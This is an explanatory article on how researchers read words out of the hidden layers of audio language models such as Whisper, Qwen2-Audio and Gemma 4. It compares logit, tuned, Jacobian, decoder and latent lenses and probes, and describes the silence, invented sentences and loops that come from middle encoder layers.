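# Reading transcripts from the inner layers of audio language models

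## How audio language models turn sound into text

An audio language model takes sound as input and uses a language model to produce text, or both text and speech. People use these models to transcribe recordings, translate speech and hold spoken conversations. Speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper do a narrower job but have much the same parts, and several audio language models contain a retrained copy of Whisper's front half. Between the sound and the text, all of these models represent the input as long lists of numbers. To find out what has happened to a sentence partway through, a researcher has to turn those numbers back into words. How far the researcher can trust those words depends a good deal on where in the model the numbers came from.

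### One sentence through Whisper

Suppose someone says "the ferry leaves at nine" in a two-second recording. The steps that follow come from *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper.

The two-second recording is a waveform of 32,000 numbers, at 16,000 samples per second. Whisper converts it into a spectrogram, which shows how loud each frequency band is at each moment. A 25-millisecond window slides along the recording in 10-millisecond steps, and each step yields one column of 80 values, one per frequency band. Two seconds give about 200 columns. Whisper always works on 30-second segments, so it pads the input to 3,000 columns. Two small convolution layers, which combine neighbouring columns, halve that to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. The ferry sentence occupies roughly the first 100 positions.

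Each position now holds a vector, 384 numbers long in the smallest Whisper and 1,280 in the largest. These vectors go through the encoder, a stack of 4 to 32 layers depending on model size. The vector that a position holds after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. A layer does not overwrite the state; it computes a change and adds it:

a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = a + FeedForward(Norm(a))

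Here h is the old state, h′ is the new one, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. The running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the *residual stream*. Because every layer adds to a vector of the same length, a tool made for the last layer can also take a state from an earlier layer as input, though the output may not make sense.

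*Attention* moves information between positions. Position i receives the sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a transformed copy of the state at position j and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to one over j. The weight wᵢⱼ is large when a "query" vector computed from position i matches a "key" vector computed from position j. In Whisper's encoder, positions receive information from both earlier and later positions, so the state over "ferry" can contain information from "nine", a second later. A position in the upper encoder therefore no longer represents only its own 20 milliseconds of sound.

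After the last encoder layer and one more normalisation, the decoder writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one from a fixed vocabulary. The decoder starts from a few control tokens that mark the beginning of the transcript, the language and the task. Every decoder layer has self-attention over the tokens so far and also *cross-attention*, in which the queries come from the decoder's states while the keys and the vectors vⱼ come from the encoder's output. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) uses the cross-attention weights to work out when each word was spoken. EllenaR (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, showed this link between sound and words more directly by replacing the first 50 encoder output vectors, which cover one second of sound, with vectors from padding. The first two words disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed.

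Words appear only at the very end. The *output matrix* W has one row per vocabulary token, and multiplying it by the decoder's final normalised state gives one score, or logit, per token:

z = W · Norm(h)

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting, the decoder outputs the most probable token, takes it as input and repeats the computation until the most probable token is an end marker. This procedure doesn't require any vector in encoder layer 12 to resemble the output matrix's row for "ferry". To get words from such a layer, a researcher has to apply the output matrix or the whole decoder to it, or train a new classifier.

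### Four designs and where to read them

Whisper's encoder has positions for the sound, while its decoder, which cross-attends to the encoder, has positions only for tokens. Most audio language models have a different layout, and this difference determines which layers a readout can be applied to.

**Some audio models use a connector to join an encoder to an existing language model.** Qwen2-Audio, from Alibaba, and Ultravox, from Fixie.ai, are built this way. The encoder processes the sound, and a small network called a connector (also projector or adapter) converts each encoder vector to the language model's width. The results go into reserved places in the input sequence, called audio positions, and the language model's ordinary self-attention handles audio and text alike. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) started their encoder from Whisper-large-v3 and pooled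 its output in pairs, so one position covers 40 milliseconds and the ferry sentence takes up 50 positions. According to *Model Card for Ultravox*, the developers trained the connector and fine-tuned a Whisper encoder but froze the language model, so audio training changed the vectors that reach the language model but not its weights.

Qwen2-Audio puts the encoder's output into the language model's input, though papers disagree about this. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) says the output enters the decoder's input as a prefix, while *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes a cross-attention model. The technical report leaves the question open because its formula for next-token prediction, which conditions the next token's probability on the encoder's output and the earlier text, fits both designs. The code in vLLM, an open-source program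 for running language models, settles it. That implementation, which is compatible with the published weights, passes the encoder's last hidden states through a projector and puts them in the placeholder positions of a standard Qwen2-class language model, with no cross-attention to the audio.

Qwen2-Audio is therefore a connector model, and Glazer and colleagues describe its layout correctly, though "prefix" is a little loose because the examples in Hugging Face's *Qwen2Audio* documentation place audio in the middle of conversations. They differ from the technical report on two other points. They call the encoder frozen, but the report lists its parameters as trainable. They also name Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, while the report names Qwen-7B and Billa names Qwen2-7B. The model's dimensions point to Qwen-7B. Billa reads layers numbered up to 31 with a width of about 4,096, and *Qwen-Audio*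 (2023), which describes the model's predecessor, gives 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for Qwen-7B.

The mix-up matters for readouts because if Qwen2-Audio did use cross-attention, its language model would have no audio positions to read. Billa applied the logit lens to Ultravox at the audio positions but to Qwen2-Audio at all positions, so the two sets of results do not cover quite the same kinds of positions. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) does use cross-attention, inserting extra cross-attention layers before each block of a frozen language model. *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid, a connector model that also feeds the outputs of intermediate encoder layers into early layers of the language model.

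Some systems turn sound into tokens called **discrete speech units** before passing it to the language model. A separate speech model turns the audio into vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list, and the numbers of those entries join the text tokens in the vocabulary. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models trained on sentences that switch between text and speech units every few words. The only training task is to predict the next token, and no example maps a stretch of speech to its own transcript. Because one output matrix covers both kinds of token, a researcher can measure how much probability the model assigns to text at a position that holds speech. The drawback is that the language model cannot distinguish between two sounds that the quantiser turns into the same units.

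**Direct projection.** Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no audio encoder. The two smallest models in the family keep an encoder of 305 million parameters. The 12B model cuts the waveform into chunks of 640 samples, 40 milliseconds each, and projects each chunk directly into the language model's embedding space, without a spectrogram. The ferry sentence again becomes 50 positions. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to handle text, audio and images this way.

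This design makes layer readouts easier to interpret. In a connector model, the sound has already been through a full encoder when it reaches the language model, so reading the language model alone cannot show whether a result comes from the encoder or the language model. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* that the decoder in Gemma 4 12B is the first stage that processes a piece of sound in context. They extract 49 states per position, the projected input plus the output of 48 layers, each 3,840 numbers long. Attention in this decoder runs only backwards, so a written instruction placed before the audio could alter every audio state after it. They leave the instruction out for that reason.

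| Design | Example | Layers that hold the sound | In the same stack as the output matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with cross-attending decoder | Whisper (largest size) | 32 encoder layers | No |
| Encoder plus connector | Qwen2-Audio | 32 encoder layers, then 32 language-model layers | Language-model layers only |
| Discrete speech units | Interleaved models built on Llama or Qwen | All language-model layers | Yes, with text and speech tokens in one vocabulary |
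| Direct projection | Gemma 4 12B | All 48 language-model layers | Yes |

### Word errors, hallucinations and loops

The standard measure of a transcript is the *word error rate* (WER), the number of substituted, dropped and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a model transcribes "the ferry leaves at nine" as "the fairy leaves nine", it has replaced one word and dropped another out of five, so its word error rate (WER) is 40 percent. The measure is crude because writing "9" for "nine" counts as much as writing "five". Radford and colleagues standardise the text before scoring to remove harmless differences of style, and on several datasets this step alone cut WER by up to half.

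A *hallucination* is fluent output text that nothing in the audio supports, such as a sentence of thanks in the transcript of a recording of an empty room. Radford and colleagues found a subtler kind in early Whisper models, which wrote plausible but nearly always wrong names for the people speaking. The models had learned to do this from training transcripts, many of which included speaker names. Further training on transcripts without such names stopped this.

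A *repetition loop* is output in which the decoder writes the same word or phrase repeatedly. EllenaR produced a mild one by restricting each encoder position in the smallest Whisper to its 50 nearest neighbours on either side. The resulting transcript contained "what leading, what leading". Bad loops continue until the decoder hits its length limit, and they inflate average WER. If the decoder adds twenty extra copies of "at nine" after the five-word ferry sentence, the 40 extra words produce a WER of 800 percent, even though the transcript contains every word the speaker said.

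### Kept, lost, corrupted, used

Four provisional definitions describe what can be true of a piece of speech information, such as the fact that the last word was "nine", at a given layer of the model.

The information is *kept* if the hidden states at that layer differ reliably between recordings of "nine" and recordings of other words. The states at all positions are compared together, because attention may have moved the evidence elsewhere in the sequence. If the states do not differ, the information is *lost*, and no readout can recover the word from them, nor can a later layer that has only those states to work with. In Whisper's decoder, a word missing at layer 5 can still arrive at layer 6, because cross-attention gives every decoder layer access to the encoder's output.

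The information is *corrupted* if the states indicate a specific wrong answer. For example, they resemble the states that "five" normally produces, and a reader that is reliable on other recordings returns "five". Information can be both corrupted and kept, since a state may mostly resemble "five" but still carry a trace of "nine" that a better reader could detect. Finally, the information is *used* if changing only the part of the states that carries it would change the model's output.

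The final transcript is a poor guide to what happened inside the model. A correct "nine" may mean that the model kept the word and used it. It may also mean that noise erased the word and the decoder filled in a likely departure time, because it has learned which words tend to follow which. A wrong "five" may come from a lost word and a bad guess, from corruption somewhere in the encoder, or from a decoder that wrote the likelier word even though the encoder kept "nine" to the end. Glazer and colleagues built 700 synthetic sentences around this ambiguity. In one, a speaker says "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". If the transcript has "rice", it does not show which layer the error came from. A transcript that loops is also ambiguous, since the encoder's states may be good while the decoder repeats itself.

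Some information has no place in a transcript to begin with. Billa writes this as a difference between two quantities of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A transcript is almost as useful as the audio for identifying the topic a speaker is discussing, but it can be much less useful for judging whether the speaker is being sarcastic. A model that keeps information about the speaker's pitch through every layer may write exactly the same words as one that discards it at the first layer.

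## Methods for reading words out of a hidden layer

A *readout* is a procedure that turns the hidden states of one layer into words or labels. Researchers developed most readouts for text or image models and later applied some of them to speech. Two readouts can return different words from the same state because each is based on a different assumption about how a layer stores a word.

### The logit lens

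The simplest readout reuses the model's own last step. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the text model GPT-2 and applied its output matrix, which normally receives only the final state, to the states of the middle layers. For the state hₗ that a position holds after layer l, the *logit lens* gives

pₗ = softmax(W · Norm(hₗ))

where W and Norm are the output matrix and final normalisation from the model's own last step. The method needs no training.

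Take an invented model that knows three words and whose states have two numbers each. The rows of its output matrix are (2, 0) for "nine", (0, 2) for "five" and (−1, −1) for "ferry". Its final normalisation is RMSNorm, as in the language models inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Let the gains be 2 for the first entry and 1 for the second. A speaker says "nine", and the lens reads the position over that word at two depths:

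| | Layer 8 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| State | (0.34, 0.62) | (14, 2) |
| Root mean square | 0.5 | 10 |
| After division and gain | (1.36, 1.24) | (2.8, 0.2) |
| Scores for nine, five, ferry | 2.72, 2.48, −2.60 | 5.6, 0.4, −3.0 |
| Probabilities | 56%, 44%, 0.3% | 99.4%, 0.5%, 0.02% |

At layer 8 the lens slightly favours "nine" over "five", and by layer 30 "nine" has almost all the probability.

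Without the normalisation, the raw layer-8 state gives scores of 0.68, 1.24 and −0.96, which makes "five" the most likely word, at 59 percent. The order changes because the gains are missing. The raw state is also very small, which flattens the probabilities, while the raw layer-30 state gives 28, 4 and −16 and makes "nine" look certain. States tend to grow with depth because every layer adds to them, so a lens without the normalisation would show rising confidence almost regardless of what the states contain. Billa applies the final RMSNorm to every layer for this reason. But the plots in nostalgebraist's post use normalised states without the learned gain, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the formula with no normalisation.

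The lens also assumes that an early layer represents a word in the same format as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit. The final state is hₗ plus the sum of everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets that sum to zero. This is harmless if the later layers only refine a guess that is already there. nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect roughly this: a layer that adds to its input tends to keep the input's format, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees it because, as nostalgebraist notes in the same post, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, and the lens would then return nonsense.

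The logit lens can give a high probability to the wrong word even when the hidden state encodes the right one. Suppose that in the invented model, layer 20 stores "nine" as (2, 14), which is the layer-30 state with its entries swapped, and a later layer swaps them back. The logit lens at layer 20 then gives "five" a probability of 87 percent, although the swap has lost no information.

Such changes of format are called *representational drift*, and in real models they are large enough to matter. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for several text models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and of a small OPT model, the lens's top guess was often the input token. Even where the lens works, it systematically gives some tokens more probability than the model's final output does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they measured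 this bias at 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

### Correcting for a layer's format

The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues propose as a repair, inserts a small learned translation before the output step:

pₗ = softmax(W · Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Each layer gets its own matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ. The model stays frozen while training adjusts these two to minimize the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the lens's probabilities and those of the final layer. Training starts from the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For layer 20 of the invented model, the right Aₗ swaps the two entries, which brings the probability of "nine" back to 99.4 percent.

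The translator is trained to match the model's own final output, not the correct word, so training does not reward it for learning facts that do not appear in that output. This target causes problems for speech. At a speech position, an interleaved model of the kind Sternberg and colleagues studied usually predicts another speech unit, so a lens tuned on those positions would learn to predict sounds. Developers of connector models usually train them only on their text output, so the last layer's output at audio positions has no target, and a tuned lens would reproduce whatever is there. Barez and colleagues raise a related objection for text, that a translator trained towards the final answer may predict that answer directly and hide the steps in between.

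The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, gets its translation from calculus. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final state changes when someone nudges each number in the state at layer l. Barez and colleagues give the lens as

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

pₗ = softmax(W · Norm(Jₗhₗ))

where the average runs over many prompts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against taking the result as a prediction of the next token, since it indicates content that the model could put into words at some later point.

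The method requires computing an average over prompts, but it needs no labels or outputs to imitate. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the original study's recipe as 1,000 Wikipedia prompts of 128 tokens each, with the first 16 positions skipped. *Silent Alarm* used 100 prompts and attributes that number to the same study.

The lens assumes that one average matrix approximates what the later layers do to any particular state. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. Suppose the later layers of the invented model swap the two entries in half of all contexts and leave them unchanged in the rest. The average matrix then has 0.5 in every cell. It turns both (14, 2) and (2, 14) into (8, 8), so the lens returns "nine" with 88 percent probability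 for either state.

Ostrow and colleagues also show that the directions that survive the averaging are those whose effect grows through the layers, stays steady from one token position to the next and is similar across contexts. A document's topic fits this description, but the spoken word changes every few audio positions, so this lens may be less suitable for reading transcripts. Fitting the lens on text and then using it on audio positions also assumes that the later layers process both in the same way.

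On text, the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in the earlier layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives the example of a question about the Mona Lisa. At 16 percent of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens already showed competing painters, while the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64 percent onwards, the two gave almost the same results. According to Barez and colleagues, the Jacobian lens is useful in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth. Earlier layers give noise, and later ones only repeat the output.

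### The decoder lens

None of these lenses suits Whisper's encoder, whose states never pass through the output matrix. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Whisper's 32 decoder layers. They left out the encoder because they assumed its states were too different for the projection to be meaningful.

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, use the whole decoder as the reader. For input x and an encoder with n layers:

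normal output = Dec(Norm(Encₙ(x)))

decoder lens at layer i = Dec(Norm(Encᵢ(x)))

The researcher runs the first i encoder layers, skips the rest, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and gives the states at all positions to the decoder, which writes until it produces its end marker. Glazer and colleagues published the same procedure for speech under the name Encoder Lens. They found the normalisation crucial for speech too, because the decoder struggled to write coherent text without it. The method needs no new training, but it assumes that a decoder that has only received last-layer states can interpret earlier ones.

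What comes out is a complete transcript, which makes the decoder lens attractive and also hard to trust. The decoder builds the probability of a transcript word by word, from the encoder states H and the words it has already written:

P(y₁ … y_T | H) = P(y₁ | H) × P(y₂ | y₁, H) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, H)

If H holds nothing that the decoder can use, the earlier words still influence the next one, and the text can remain fluent.

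Langedijk and colleagues measured this effect in a small model they had trained to solve logic puzzles by writing true-or-false values that satisfy a given formula. When they replaced the encoder states with random noise, the decoder still listed variables and values in the correct order. The puzzles have only 242 well-formed answers, and on average 29 percent of them satisfy a given formula, so a random well-formed guess is right 29 percent of the time. The first two encoder layers scored below that rate, although nearly all of their wrong answers were well formed. Transcripts have no known guessing rate. The nearest equivalent would be to run the lens on noise, or on states from an unrelated recording, and see what the decoder writes. This check matters for speech encoders, whose middle layers have yielded silence, invented sentences and loops.

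Patchscopes is a related method for language-model layers. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher takes a prompt that invites repetition, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", copies one hidden state into the position of the question mark, and lets the model continue. Here too, a full language model turns the hidden state into words. The copied state may also be unlike anything that normally occurs at that position, which can distort the answer.

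### Trained probes

A *linear word probe* is a new classifier for a single layer:

p = softmax(Vhₗ + c)

The matrix V has one row per word and the vector c has one entry per word. Training fits both to recordings in which someone has marked when each word occurs, while the audio model stays frozen. Sternberg and colleagues trained separate probes for each model and layer on 5 million speech positions, with the 10,000 most frequent text tokens and all their test words as possible answers. The probe works with any format that a linear map can undo, such as a rotation, but only if a weighted sum of the state's entries can separate the words.

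With 10,000 words and states of 3,000 numbers, such a probe has 30 million adjustable weights, enough that it can memorise its training data. The usual safeguard is a *control task*, in which the researcher assigns random labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. Barez and colleagues define *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If a probe does well on both, its accuracy is little evidence about the states. They also caution against inferring that a property is absent because a probe failed to find it.

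A word probe outputs only single words, but it can still predict one that the sound doesn't support. Attention has already mixed information about the surrounding words into each state, and the probe can learn from its training data which words tend to appear in which contexts. Sternberg and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict the next word before the speaker says it. On natural speech, the correct word was among the probes' top ten predictions in at least one layer for more than half of the words. Some of a current-word probe's success may come from the same kind of prediction.

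*Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) avoids the laborious work of labelling when each word occurs. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) describes the problem it solves, which is that recordings usually come with transcripts, but nobody knows which stretch of sound belongs to which letter. Under CTC, a classifier outputs one symbol for every audio frame, either a character or a special blank. A fixed rule then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks. For example, eight frames labelled f, f, e, r, blank, r, y, y become "ferry". Without the blank, the two r's would merge and leave "fery".

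Many frame sequences collapse to the same word, and Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, add them all up:

P(transcript) = sum, over all frame sequences that collapse to it, of p₁(s₁) × p₂(s₂) × … × p_F(s_F)

Training raises this total. Suppose there are two frames, the transcript is the single letter "a", and the classifier gives "a" 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in each frame. The sequences "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a" all produce the transcript "a", and their total is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. The remaining 0.16 is the probability of two blanks, which produce an empty transcript. The classifier predicts each frame independently, as *CR-CTC* (2024) notes, so its predictions don't depend on the letters it has already produced, and it is much less able than a decoder to compose a sentence.

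Billa trained a linear classifier of this type on nine layers of each model, using 1,000 recordings split 80/20 between training and testing. The score is one minus the *character error rate*, which is the word error rate computed on characters. At Whisper's layer 31, the probe scored only 0.26, although Whisper transcribes well, so a low score from this probe is weak evidence that a layer has lost the words. Billa also fitted a simpler probe that predicts how often each character occurs in the transcript, ignoring character order.

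### Comparing speech states with text states

The *latent lens* replaces the output matrix with examples. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, designed it for models that take images. They ran about 3 million picture captions through the language model as text and stored the state of each token at eight layers. To interpret a state that came from an image, they looked for the stored states with the highest cosine similarity,

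cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The words belonging to the nearest stored states serve as the description. There is no training, only a large one-time computation. Across 15 models, a GPT-5 judge rated 68 percent of image positions as interpretable with this method and 24 percent with the logit lens. Some of what looks like an unreadable state, then, is a mismatch between the state and the output matrix.

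For speech, Sternberg and colleagues collected many occurrences of each test word in ordinary text, averaged their states at each layer, and ranked these averages by similarity to each speech state. This method assumes that a layer's state for a spoken word points in roughly the same direction as its state for the written word. Krojer and colleagues allowed matches between different layers and found that image states in the first layers resembled text states from the middle ones, around layers 8 to 16. If speech states behave similarly, comparing states only within the same layer would miss some matches.

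### What was fitted, and where the words come from

When a readout returns "nine", the word may come from the hidden state or from the method used to read it. How likely the method is to have supplied the word depends on what was fitted beforehand and on how much knowledge of language the method contains.

| Readout | Reads | Fitted beforehand | How the reader could supply a word |
|---|---|---|---|
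| Logit lens | One position | Nothing | Bias of the output matrix towards some tokens |
| Tuned lens | One position | A translation per layer, to match the final output | Imitating what later layers would compute |
| Jacobian lens | One position | An average matrix per layer | Tokens that the average favours |
| Latent lens | One position | Nothing, but needs a bank of text states | A short list of candidates |
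| Linear word probe | One position | A classifier, on labelled speech | Word frequencies and typical contexts |
| CTC character probe | Each position separately | A classifier, on speech with transcripts | Letter frequencies |
| Decoder lens | All positions together | Nothing | A full language model, one word after another |

A reading method can add content of its own even if it needs no training. The decoder lens needs none and can add the most. The logit lens can add the least, since it only rescales the state and multiplies it by one matrix. If the logit lens returns a word that fits the context but not the sound, and bias towards common tokens can't explain this, then the model's own layers had already put that word into the state. With a decoder lens, the same wrong word could have come from the encoder or the decoder.

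Every ranking method returns a top candidate word for every hidden state, even when the audio at that position is a cough. A single word from a single position is very little evidence, so researchers score readouts over many words.

### Scores, and what chance does to them

*Recall@k* is the share of spoken words for which the correct token is among the reader's k highest-ranked candidates. A spoken word covers several positions, and different words become readable at different layers, so Sternberg and colleagues report a cumulative version. It counts a word as found if the correct token is in the top k at any position within the word and at any layer up to a chosen depth. If a word is split into several tokens, they check only the first.

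*Bag-of-tokens precision*, which Billa uses for the logit lens, is the fraction of positions whose top token occurs anywhere in the correct transcript. If the lens returns "nine", "ferry", "ferry", "the" and "of" for "the ferry leaves at nine", precision is 4 out of 5. The wrong order and the missing "leaves" and "at" don't affect the score, so a lens that returned "the" at every position would score 1.

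The *saturation layer* is where the model settles on an output token. Lioubashevski and colleagues define it as the earliest layer after which the logit lens's top token never changes. Glazer and colleagues describe it the same way in words, but their formula gives the first layer whose top token equals the final one. If the top tokens in a five-layer decoder are "five", "nine", "five", "nine", "nine", the formula gives layer 2 and the stricter definition gives layer 4. Lioubashevski and colleagues also give a reason for caution. In GPT-2, the best token tends to settle first, then the second-best, and so on, but they found the same pattern in an untrained copy with random weights.

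Cumulative recall has a more serious problem, because it rewards the reader for having many tries. In the data of Sternberg and colleagues, the median word covers 6 speech positions. In a model with 28 layers that makes 6 × 28 = 168 tries per word. Suppose a common word such as "at" appears in the lens's top ten at one state in a hundred for reasons that have nothing to do with the sound. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be

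1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.82

and the lens would "find" the word 82 percent of the time without any evidence. For a token that turns up once in a thousand states, the figure is 15 percent. Real tries are far from independent, because neighbouring layers and positions hold similar states. But even if the 168 tries are worth only 20 independent ones, the common word gets 18 percent where a single try would give it 1.

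Sternberg and colleagues correct for this with *frequency-matched distractors*. For each spoken word, they draw 20 other words that are about equally common in text and score them at the same positions and layers, under the same rule. They match frequency because a lens may favour common tokens. Distractors drawn evenly from the vocabulary would mostly be rare words that hardly ever reach the top ten, which would make the lens look better than it is. If "at" scores 82 percent and its distractors score 80, there is almost no evidence that the lens is picking up the spoken word. The actual gaps are much wider. On short synthetic sentences, the latent lens found 68.1 percent of the spoken words in one Llama-based model, against 14.8 percent of the distractors.

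The any-position rule also raises recall. With the logit lens on the same model, Recall@10 was 61.7 percent when any position counted and 33.9 percent when only the last position of each word did. Recall figures from different readouts are not directly comparable either, because ten guesses are more likely to include the correct word when there are fewer candidates. The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, the word probe roughly 10,000 tokens, and the latent lens only the words in its bank.

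Even when distractors are matched for frequency, the correct word can rank high simply because it fits the context. "Paper" may be as common as "nine", but it doesn't fit after "the ferry leaves at", so a model that received only those four words could still rank "nine" far above its distractors. Ruling this out would require distractors that fit the sentence equally well, such as "five" and "ten", or recordings that contain unlikely words, like the "white lice" sentences that Glazer and colleagues built.

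## Silence, invented sentences and loops from the middle of speech encoders

Whisper's decoder usually outputs nothing when it receives states from the encoder's lowest layers. With states from higher layers, it outputs fluent sentences about unrelated things, and at still higher layers it repeats one phrase over and over for many recordings. It rarely produces a rough version of the transcript from an intermediate layer. The words of the recording appear last, and in the largest model they appear only with states from the final two of 32 layers.

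### A hackathon project in 2022

The first signs of this came from a 48-hour interpretability hackathon that Alignment Jam (2022) ran from 11 to 13 November. In *Interpreting Catastrophic Failure Modes in OpenAI's Whisper*, which came first for novelty, Rees, Hughes and Reid studied why the model sometimes repeats itself. Ellena Reid is the EllenaR whose later experiments with Whisper's encoder positions are discussed above. John Hughes described the layer experiments separately in *Whisper Interpretability*, under his username, jplhughes (2022).

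Hughes removed layers from a Whisper model with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers, which matches Whisper-medium. Removing up to 8 encoder layers did little harm to the transcript. Beyond 10 the quality fell gradually, and beyond 15 the model produced repetitions and "junk". Removing more than 3 decoder layers made the output unreadable. Hughes called both experiments a logit lens, but the encoder experiment, which ran the full decoder on the output of a shortened encoder, used the method that was named the decoder lens a year later.

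He noticed that the junk looked very much like Whisper's ordinary hallucinations and suggested that removing layers might be a good way to induce them. He also noticed that the later encoder layers mainly helped with words late in the transcript. The summary doesn't give error rates or the number of recordings, so the thresholds are rough.

One of the anonymous judges guessed that induction heads cause the loops. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If the decoder mistakenly writes "at nine at", such a head makes "nine" more likely as the next word, and every repetition strengthens the pattern. This would explain why a loop continues once it has begun, but not why unfinished encoder states would make the first mistake more likely. The guess also fits poorly with a later finding by Glazer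 and colleagues that changing the decoder's self-attention, where induction heads would be, had no measurable effect on loops in unmodified Whisper.

### One sentence at 24 depths

Langedijk and colleagues tested the procedure more systematically on the base, small and medium versions of Whisper, which have 6, 12 and 24 encoder layers. They used 100 sentences in each of nine languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch, Japanese, Arabic, Persian and Turkish. The recordings came from CoVoST 2, a dataset with a transcript and a translation for each clip.

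Their main example is an English speaker saying "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". The table shows Whisper-medium's output from each encoder layer. The last column gives each output's error rate against the 14 spoken words.

| Encoder layer | Decoder output | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Nothing | 100% |
| 8 | "of the world" | 100% |
| 9 | "tornado" | 100% |
| 10 | A 12-word sentence about new technology | 100% |
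| 11 | "tornado" again | 100% |
| 12 | A 21-word sentence about being a fan of a channel | 129% |
| 13 | An unfinished sentence with "turn it over to you" twice | 164% |
| 14 | A greeting to someone called Tony | 100% |
| 15–19 | The spoken sentence, with "news" instead of "in use" | 14% |
| 20 | The spoken sentence, with "used" instead of "in use" | 14% |
| 21–24 | The spoken sentence, correct | 0% |

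The average error rate per layer is a poor guide to the first 14 layers because it can't distinguish a model that writes nothing from one that invents text. An empty transcript scores exactly 100 percent, and so does an invented sentence about new technology. Only the length of the invented text raises the rate further. Langedijk and colleagues also sorted the outputs by type. The sequence in the table held for most recordings in all nine languages.

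It also held for the other two model sizes, except that the early layers of Whisper-small produced single irrelevant words where the other models produced nothing. In their results section, Langedijk and colleagues take the silence to mean that the information isn't ready for transcription yet, while in their limitations section they attribute empty and invented output to representational drift.

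They also compared two tasks on the same recordings. Error rates fell at earlier layers when the decoder transcribed than when it translated into English, and they conclude that the encoder represents what transcription needs before what translation needs. But Whisper's encoder computes the same states for both tasks, because the control token that selects the task goes only to the decoder. The difference could equally mean that the decoder needs cleaner input to translate than to transcribe.

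Similar invented sentences and loops also appear in a model that never processes sound, so their cause isn't peculiar to speech. Langedijk and colleagues applied the method to NLLB-600M, a text translation model with 12 encoder layers. Decoding from the first layer turned a sentence about a man appearing on a shopping channel into a fluent French sentence about television and pausing a conversation, and a sentence about a medical researcher into dozens of repetitions of "le professeur de la médecine". Across the test set, repetitions were frequent in the first half of the encoder and fell to a normal level near the middle, where translation quality also improved most.

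### The largest Whisper

Langedijk and colleagues tested Whisper only up to the medium size. Glazer and colleagues used Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers, and Qwen2-Audio. Their Encoder Lens is the same operation as DecoderLens, but they don't cite that work. They took the idea from Diffusion Lens, which generates images from the intermediate layers of a text-to-image model's text encoder. They tested 400 clips of English and Spanish audiobooks and of Mandarin speech.

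Up to about layer 22, Whisper-large-v3 mostly wrote nothing or isolated punctuation marks. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes wrote well-formed sentences that began like the recording but continued with different content. One speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe an upsetting day. From layer 26, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Loops began at layer 27 and were most common at layer 30. Only layers 31 and 32 gave proper transcripts.

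About 60 percent of the clips showed the repetition pattern. Glazer and colleagues don't define how much repetition counts as a loop or tie the figure to a particular layer, so it is best read as a rough share of the clips that looped somewhere near the top of the encoder.

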